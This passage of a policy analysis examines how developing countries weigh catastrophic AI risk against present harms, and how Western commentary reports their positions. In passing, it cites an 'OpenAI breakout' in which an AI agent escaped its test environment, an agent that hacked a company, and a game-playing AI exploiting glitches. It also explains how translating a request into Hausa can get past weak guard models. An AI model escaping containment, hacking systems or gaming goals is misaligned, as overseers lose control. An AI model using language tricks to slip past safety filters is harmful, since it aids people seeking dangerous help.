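A country can also reduce the damage at home without influencing any company. If AI helped someone make a pathogen, faster outbreak detection and more hospital capacity would save lives wherever the model came from. If Country B could cut its own deaths by 2% this way, it would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the advice line. The same clinics and laboratories would also help against cholera. For a poor country, preparing for the consequences may well be a better use of money than trying to influence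 developers, at least for catastrophes it could survive.

None of this works against permanent loss of control or human extinction. Prevention is almost the only protection against those outcomes, and the jurisdiction problem again applies in full.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

People who want to discuss present harms often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000, half of them British, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

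One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause. The second experiment introduced separate ratings of how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be, and the third used all three measures. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

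Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it slightly raised their belief that AI could cause such harms.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results justify, but they do make a large effect on public concern unlikely. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely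 than existential ones.

These experiments measure concern, which isn't limited in the way a diplomat's time is, so they don't settle what happens to diplomats. A survey participant who becomes more worried about extinction can go on worrying about bias just as much. But a diplomat who has ten hours a week for AI and must spend four of them on frontier models has six left for everything else, however strongly she feels about bias. Her work on bias could fall by 40% even if the experiments found no distraction.

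The participants were also American and British people who read a few headlines once. Nobody knows how officials from Malawi would respond after years of attending AI meetings and depending on other governments for money. A record of how their delegations spend their time would be more useful than a survey of their opinions.

There is some evidence that limited attention is a problem. Danish (2026), of the South Centre, complains in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that governments discuss AI in many forums with overlapping agendas, and that this has sometimes pushed developing countries' priorities aside. He asks the UN's scientific panel to map where these discussions take place and whether developing countries are adequately represented there. He does not propose that anyone stop discussing safety. If the problem is too many forums, merging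 some of them would help more than dropping one subject.

The international texts so far show little sign that attention to catastrophe has displaced present harms. Governments included both at Bletchley, left out both in New Delhi, and hardly mentioned catastrophe in their Geneva speeches. Discussing one can even help with the other. Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2026, and participants used it to ask for chips and investment.

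Money is less of an obstacle than time, at least under current proposals. Finland and Norway want companies to test their models before release, and the companies would presumably pay, so Kenya wouldn't have to choose between testing and teachers' salaries. The objection about money would be much stronger if a future agreement required poor countries to fund their own testing institutes.

### Whether safety limits would protect those already ahead

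Pakistan told the Security Council that a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from technology. No international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so nobody can observe how one would affect latecomers. The argument has to rest on how such limits would probably work and on comparable cases.

The worry has a serious precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while they worked towards disarmament, and the other members agreed never to acquire any. More than fifty years later, all five still have them. A government that remembers this has reason to ask what happens if it accepts a limit on AI and the leaders in AI never give anything up.

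A safety rule could favour incumbents in at least two ways. First, if every developer must pay $5 million for a safety evaluation, a company with revenue of $10 billion will barely notice, but a start-up in Lagos with revenue of $10 million will spend half of it. Second, if a licence depends on a record of safely running large models, only companies that already run them can get one.

A badly designed rule could do both, but good design can prevent that. Suppose capability were measurable on a single scale, with the leaders at 100 and a joint African project at 20. A safety rule that capped everyone at 110 would stop the leaders first and let the project catch up. If the rule instead allowed only established companies to go above 50, the project would be stuck at 50 and the gap would become permanent.

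Developing countries often benefit from frontier models a few years late, when the price has come down. Even the fair cap would delay those benefits further by slowing progress at the frontier. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models are.

The gap also grew without any such limit. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports an analysis by the think tank RAND of visits to the websites of major AI models. American models received about 93% of visits in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. Website visits are a crude measure, and they don't show who could build a rival. But this concentration existed while the American government was pursuing deregulation, so rejecting safety rules would leave it in place.

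The gatekeeping argument is most convincing when applied to limits on open models. In Somide's comparison, the tokenizer with the lowest average penalty for African languages came from Gemma 4, an open model. Its penalty was 2.38 times English, compared with 3.31 for the older tokenizer used for GPT-4. A ban on all open models would take away one of the cheaper options for African developers. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect the versions of Gemma 4 that Somide tested, because they are small.

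The gatekeeping argument is a good reason to insist on a say in the rules and to scrutinise thresholds, licences and fees, but a weak reason to oppose every limit. Anyone who makes it should be able to name a limit they would accept. Pakistan's call for every state to take part in setting one is a first step towards that.

### What civil society groups in developing countries want

Two networks of digital rights groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement before the Geneva meeting in July 2026. They objected to what they call "AI extractivism", in which poorer countries supply labour, minerals, energy and water but have no power over the results. They asked for a publicly owned computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use, and for a binding treaty on companies' human rights violations.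 In Lean's account, they did not mention catastrophic risk.

These groups are nevertheless willing to limit AI. They want a global moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want AI development to follow the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Anyone who accepts that principle can't dismiss catastrophic risk merely because it is uncertain, though the groups don't draw that conclusion themselves.

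Workers' organisations make narrower demands. Members of the African Content Moderators Union, who helped write the study by Pidoux and colleagues, want better conditions and recognition as skilled workers. They do not object to data work itself. Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants AI companies to find out what their contractors pay. Neither demand competes with frontier safety, except perhaps for time at conferences.

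### The case for caring about highly capable AI

The paper by Cecil Abungu and colleagues, which a Canadian think tank published in December 2024, makes the opposite case. Two of its authors belong to the ILINA Program, an AI governance research group that Abungu coordinates. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poverty, war and weak institutions take up much of poorer governments' attention. But they argue that these same problems make developing countries more vulnerable to highly capable AI, which they define as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people.

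They describe six dangers. The last column of the table adds a present harm or event that each one resembles.

| Danger | Why developing countries are exposed | Present counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Many depend on exporting cheap labour, which AI could replace | Insecure data work |
| More destructive wars | Conflict is frequent, and foreign states supply weapons | AI-assisted drones |
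| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, data protection and civil society are often weak | AI surveillance of critics |
| Mass manipulation | People trust technology more and have had less schooling | Misinformation |
| Cultural subordination | Training data contains little from their cultures | Language exclusion |
| Mass death from AI pursuing the wrong goals | Other countries develop the systems | The OpenAI breakout |

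Only some of these are catastrophic risks. Mass death is one, and wars with AI-designed pathogens could be, but cultural subordination, though serious, is not. The wider list is useful because it makes "present or future" look like a poor way to divide the subject. For example, a minister who worries about misinformation already has a reason to worry about AI that is much better at persuasion.

AI could take outsourced work away from poorer countries. Rich countries' companies send work there because wages are low. If AI does the same work for less, the companies can bring it home, and the country that loses it has no say in the decision. More than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing company Sama, according to WageIndicator. AI did not necessarily cause Meta's decision, but the job losses show, on a small scale, how exposed an economy can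 be to a foreign company's choices.

Armed groups in poor countries can get advanced weapons without building them. This is a reply to the common objection to the argument about war, that such groups may lack the necessary skills and computing power. Foreign governments already supply drones and other arms to the sides in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, smugglers can move commercial equipment, and prices tend to fall.

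The section on manipulation is less convincing. Surveys do find that people in countries such as Brazil and India trust AI more than people in rich countries do. But the claim that they are therefore more vulnerable to manipulation relies partly on research that links less education to belief in false scientific claims. That link may not hold for manipulation by a chatbot over months, which is different from believing a false claim.

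Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could cause mass deaths because developers cannot yet reliably make it pursue the goals they intend. Their evidence in 2024 was modest, such as an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches. The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 is better evidence. The authors add that mass deaths in poorer countries would be especially unjust if the technology was built elsewhere and mainly for others' benefit.

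The paper shows that developing countries have a great deal at stake, but a country can have much at stake and little ability to reduce the risk, like Country B in the worked example. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that people can use foreign AI over the internet even when a government blocks it, and that the data centres may be outside its control. They recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, national policies that cover it, and coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. The coalitions matter most, because only they increase the share of the risk that a small country can remove.

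When AI is controlled abroad, a government thus has less reason to prioritize acting alone, because it can do little about foreign companies. But since it cannot stop a shock at its source, it also has more to gain from working with other countries on rules that can. Governments that use the jurisdiction argument usually mention only the limits of acting alone.

### Measures that serve both aims

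Some measures would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, so a government could support them without deciding which to prioritize. Safety testing in more languages is probably the best example.

AI companies use guard models to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested how well these models work for African languages. The best scored over 97 out of 100 in English, on a measure that counts both missed dangers and false alarms. Every family of models tested did best in English, and the researchers warn that English tests give a misleading impression of safety elsewhere.

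A guard model that works poorly in Hausa is mainly a problem for Hausa speakers, who may get harmful advice on medicine or self-harm. But it could also endanger everyone else, because someone in any country who wants help with a pathogen can translate the request into Hausa and translate the answer back. If the model answers in Hausa, its refusal in English achieves very little. So when a Nigerian minister asks for Hausa testing because of language exclusion, that testing also matters to people worried about bioterrorism.

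Researchers could start on this soon. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) assessed which African languages have enough text, good enough translation and other support for safety tests. Of more than 2,000 languages on the continent, it rated 15 as fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yorùbá, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. The ratings partly reflect whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy, which has little to do with whether a test would work. They also use scores from older models, so more languages may be ready now.

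Cost is a modest obstacle. At the ratio Somide found for GPT-5, a set of tests that costs $10,000 to run in English would cost about $74,000 in Amharic. That is a lot for a university in Addis Ababa but very little for OpenAI, which is an argument for making the developer pay.

Language testing does much less to prevent loss of control, because an AI agent can break out of its test environment whether or not it speaks Yorùbá. A government that supported only this kind of measure would address misuse but leave loss of control to others.

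Incident reporting would cover more of it. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal already calls for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents. A shared register could include both an agent that hacked a company and an automated system that wrongly stopped people's benefits. Countries without frontier companies would gain most, since they otherwise learn about failures abroad from the news or not at all. The threshold for "serious" would have to be low enough to include most harms in developing countries, but high enough that people could still find the near-catastrophes among the reports.

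Data workers could be useful sources for such a register, because some of them see harmful material and faulty outputs before the public does. But of the 63 workers who answered the question about problems at work in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Kenya could use its own law to protect workers who report dangers, whatever their contracts say.

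## How Western commentary has reported these positions

Most people learn what a minister said about AI from journalists or think tanks, who may summarize a whole speech in one line. A summary that short can easily turn "this is not our priority" into "this is not real". Supporters of AI safety rules might then dismiss the government as an opponent. We need to compare Western writers' sentences with the original statements to test whether they often make this mistake.

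### Seven descriptions from six pieces

Ashby, who works on foreign policy in Washington, argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that both kinds of risk deserve attention. The article probably dates from early 2024, because Uganda had recently taken over the presidency of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Ashby wanted the movement to help shape the world's approach to both kinds of risk. The article attributes no opinion on catastrophic risk to any developing country's government, so it contains no such claim to check against a speech.

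Dunya News, a Pakistani broadcaster, republished the Reuters report *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The table compares this report and Ashby's article with the round-up by Jahangir and Hendrix and three pieces from earlier sections.

| Piece | Description | Based on | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon UK, 2023 | Countries at Bletchley agreed that AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity" | The Bletchley Declaration | Mostly, but they did not call the risk existential |
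| Ashby, around early 2024 | Both kinds of risk "have profound global implications" | No government's statement | It makes no claim about what governments believe |
| Abungu and colleagues, December 2024 | Poverty, war and weak institutions take up much of poorer governments' attention | Conditions in those countries | Yes, as an explanation of priorities |
| Richardson, 2026 | "Several leaders" in Geneva warned about loss of control | The Global Dialogue in July | No, the warning in the transcript came from a campaigner |
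| Jahangir and Hendrix, 28 September 2026 | Nigeria "pushed back against a risk-first approach" | Nigeria's Assembly speech | Partly |
| Jahangir and Hendrix, 28 September 2026 | Pakistan "took a middle position on slowing AI" | Pakistan's Security Council speech | Partly |
| Dunya News (Reuters), 30 September 2026 | Developing nations want "a greater role in shaping the rules" | Speeches in New York | Yes |

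None of the seven descriptions says that developing countries think catastrophic AI risk is unreal. Richardson makes the worst error by overstating how worried governments sounded.

Seven descriptions are too few to show how common the mistake is. If one in five Western descriptions made it, a random sample of seven would still contain no examples about 21% of the time. If half made it, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so finding none looks like good evidence against the claim that Western commentary often makes the mistake. But these seven are not a random sample, and three of them come from the same week. The claim is unproven, and a larger sample could still support it.

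### Nigeria

Jahangir and Hendrix's label for Nigeria makes Vice-President Kashim Shettima sound less dismissive than he was. They describe Nigeria as pushing back against a "risk-first approach", which suggests an objection to the priority given to risk. In the text of the speech that Premium Times published, Shettima made a charge of alarmism and did not rank risk against other subjects.

The round-up quoted the "paranoia" sentence directly below the label, so readers could judge for themselves. It also quoted Shettima's remark that people could use AI to wage war. It left out the knife comparison, the sentence about distrust and the invitation to direct AI away from humanity's "destruction". That last phrase is the closest Shettima came to admitting that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the round-up slightly understates how far he acknowledged the risk.

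The Nigerian website NigerianEye used a harsher label in *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria's UNGA address* (2026), which has the subheading "Nigeria pushes back against AI fear-mongering". Shettima blamed distrust "among us" and did not accuse anyone of spreading fear on purpose, which is what fear-mongering means. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made that accusation.

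The same article's headline lists "AI safety" first, ahead of climate finance and Nigeria's demand for a Security Council seat. Nigeria had neither asked for safer AI, as the headline alone might suggest, nor accused anyone of scaremongering, as the subheading alone might suggest. NigerianEye also quotes Shettima on a "CFTA Declaration" where the published text has the Sirte Declaration, so its writer may have worked from a recording.

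"Called fear of AI paranoia and blamed much of it on distrust" would have been a better label than either.

### Pakistan

Jahangir and Hendrix described Pakistan's position in three ways on one page. They wrote in the introduction that Pakistan "backed calls to pace frontier AI". In the entry for Pakistan, they wrote that it took "a middle position on slowing AI" and, in the text below, that it takes such calls seriously. These claims differ, since a government can take a proposal seriously and then vote against it.

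Geo News reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said humans must limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which goes further than taking the idea seriously. But Dar did not endorse any particular plan for pacing AI, and he warned that a pace set by a few would shut others out. So "backed" is accurate for the principle of limiting AI but too strong for the proposals others had made.

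The "middle position" label is a mistake because it combines the question of whether AI needs limits with the question of whether every state must help set them. If governments were scored from 0 to 10 on each question, Dar's speech might earn Pakistan an 8 on the first and a 9 on the second. On a single scale from "speed up" to "slow down", Pakistan would be near 5, alongside a government with no strong opinion on either question.

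Pakistani outlets also differed on what the speech was about. Three of their headlines, mentioned earlier, focused on human control, inequality and cooperation, while a fourth, *Pakistan Urges Measures to Keep AI Out of Global Arms Race* (Gilani, 2026), focused on the arms race. The Express Tribune put inequality in its headline and the arms race in the line beneath it. Dar had talked about all of these subjects, but of the four headlines, only Geo's makes clear that he wanted humans to control AI itself.

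### Reuters and the demand for a greater say

Reuters and the round-up, published two days apart, drew almost opposite contrasts between the West and other countries. Jahangir and Hendrix began the round-up with American and European governments debating how to "regulate and slow" frontier AI while the rest of the world approached the question differently. Reuters contrasted developing countries' interest in regulation with US President Donald Trump's dismissal of AI risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

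Both contrasts are partly true, but Reuters' fits that week's speeches better. According to Xinhua, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Jahangir and Hendrix's own entries include Türkiye's demand for a UN convention on AI, and Pakistan clearly took part in the debate about pace. At the end, they say how many leaders backed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal but don't name them. Readers therefore learn that South Africa's foreign minister wanted an African role in setting the rules, but not that its president had signed a call to control frontier models three days earlier.

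Reuters' main claim, that developing countries want a greater say, is well supported. Its best evidence comes from the French Security Council meeting, where the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to developing countries being given standards they had not adequately helped to write.

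This fills part of a gap in the record of that meeting. DR Congo objected to others making the rules, but the quoted lines don't show whether Wagner accepted catastrophic risk. The country's position on that risk should therefore stay unclassified.

The Reuters report offers less support for another sentence, which says that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced "growing concerns" about AI after several safety breaches and researchers' warnings about potentially severe risks. A reader would assume that the leaders shared the researchers' fears. The report quotes Wagner on participation and gives four questions from Khalilur Rahman: who designs AI, who benefits, who bears its risks and who is accountable for harm. Neither of them mentions a severe risk. Dar did mention one, at the meeting where Wagner spoke, so quoting Dar would have supported the sentence better.

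Rahman's remarks are also imperfect evidence of developing countries' views. Reuters calls him Bangladesh's foreign minister and adds that he chaired the debate, but he was there as President of the General Assembly, and Bangladesh's prime minister had spoken for Bangladesh.

### How a low priority could turn into disbelief

Commentators can misreport a government's view by taking it from people who don't speak for that government. Ashby's examples of experts on near-term risks include Joy Buolamwini, Kate Crawford and Safiya Noble, who all work in the United States, and Ashby adds Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president. Putting present harms first is therefore a respectable position in the West too. An American professor's claim that talk of extinction is a distraction is not evidence of what Kenya's president thinks. Civil society groups in developing countries are closer to the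 people affected, but they don't speak for governments either and often oppose them.

A writer can also generalise from one speech. Nigeria's was one of 128 in the debate that raised AI, and it is not a safe guide even to Nigeria's own position. In November 2025, ten months before the "paranoia" speech, Shettima delivered a message to the G20 summit in Johannesburg in which President Bola Tinubu urged global ethical standards for AI and warned that the technology must not deepen inequality or marginalisation, according to Nairametrics (2025). A reporter who heard only one of Shettima's two speeches would have called Nigeria either a supporter of global rules or a sceptic, depending on the speech. The two don't contradict each other, because ethical standards are not a response to catastrophe, but a government that asks for global standards is hardly opposed to every restraint on AI.

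An omission is harder to interpret in a press report than in an official text, because the reporter may have left the subject out. Suppose Wagner had devoted a tenth of her speech to loss of control. A passage quoted at random would have been about something else nine times out of ten, and a journalist writing about the demand for a greater say would have been even less likely to quote the part on loss of control. So a quotation that doesn't mention catastrophe is almost no evidence of disbelief, even though the same omission from the complete speech might have been quite good evidence.

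The easiest mistake of the four is to treat opposition to a particular control as disbelief in the risk. In his full speech, Dar's warning about gatekeeping is an argument about who should run AI safety, but it sounds like an argument against AI safety when quoted alone.

A writer who requires a clear denial before calling Nigeria a denier should require one for the United States too. Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and added that it would watch the technology closely. This shows only that he opposes international control. The evidence that he rejects existential risk is the "hoax" remark.

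### Making governments sound more worried than they are

The opposite error comes mainly from speeches about weapons. Quoted alone, Pakistan's call in September 2025 to prohibit "applications without meaningful human control" could be read as a demand to ban any AI that people cannot control. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* gives the context, a warning that unregulated AI could destabilise global security, "particularly in military applications". The word "particularly" leaves a little room for civilian systems, but a campaigner who cited the call as support for shutting down a frontier model would be greatly overstating it.

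Geo News' headline on the November 2026 debate has a similar problem. Geo News wrote that Pakistan "seeks AI guardrails", which in most AI coverage means limits on what a model may do, but Pakistan's ambassador had mainly asked for limits on what armed forces may do. The full headline also mentions an arms race, so only someone who skims would misread it.

Even the phrase "legally binding" can mislead. According to the United Nations summary of the September 2025 debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding instrument by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control. Supporting that call would not commit a government to any limit on commercial AI.

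Mozambique is a better example of a developing country that took loss of control seriously early on. At the Security Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, spoke about humans losing control of AI and cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story of a novice who enchants a broom and cannot make it stop. He said governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk.

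Gonçalves accepted that the danger was possible and that it would justify a treaty if evidence of it emerged, so his position was not a rejection. But he did not say that such evidence already existed. Leaving out that condition would make a sensible contingency plan look like a demand for a treaty in 2023.

Collective terms such as "world leaders" and "officials" exaggerate agreement in a different way, because they can hide the positions of individual governments. Xinhua headlined its report on the opening of the 2026 debate with "world leaders" calling for stronger AI safeguards, but the article includes Trump's refusal to rein AI in. It also reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted the capacity to audit AI models and said France intended to join the race to build them. Klare (2025) wrote in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that officials had told UN meetings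 about "the need for increased international scrutiny of AI". That is a fair description of Panama and Guatemala, but the United States used one of those meetings to reject centralised international control.

Signatures can be misread in the same way. The eleven developing countries at Bletchley agreed to a description of the danger, but a commentator could easily present them as supporters of strict limits on frontier AI. Jahangir and Hendrix avoided this mistake with another text from the same week, the Partners for Multilateralism Declaration, which Barbados, Brazil, India and Kenya signed. They noted that it was about UN reform and was not specifically an AI initiative, which makes readers less likely to count those four countries as supporters of such limits because they signed it.

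### Who gains

Milei argued that governments gain from fear of AI, and Dar warned that safety rules could shut out countries that are behind. Neither accused journalists of misreading developing countries, so we have to infer who gains from such misreading.

If people came to believe that developing countries consider catastrophic AI risk a fantasy, governments that oppose international control would benefit, because they could dismiss it as a rich-world obsession. More governments would also appear to agree with Trump than actually do, according to the record.

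Some supporters of strict rules could gain from the same mistake. Ashby complains that the G7, the OECD and the British-led safety summit have a disproportionate influence on the discussion of AI risk. If everyone else seems uninterested, a small group can write the rules without feeling that it has left anyone out. It could also more comfortably ignore Wagner's complaint about receiving other people's standards, because the complaint would look like a lack of interest in safety.

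The opposite misreading, that these governments support limits on frontier AI, helps campaigners for such limits, at least for a while. They can cite dozens of governments as supporters and make a treaty look close. The problem emerges in negotiations, when a minister who warned about AI in nuclear command turns out to have no instructions on commercial models.

Developing countries could lose bargaining power if they are counted as supporters of AI safety rules too early. Many of them want computing power, training and a say in decisions, and might offer their support for the rules in return. If other governments believe Kenya has already agreed, for example, they don't need to offer it chips for its signature. A government therefore has some reason not to correct a report that it is sceptical, even when the report is wrong.
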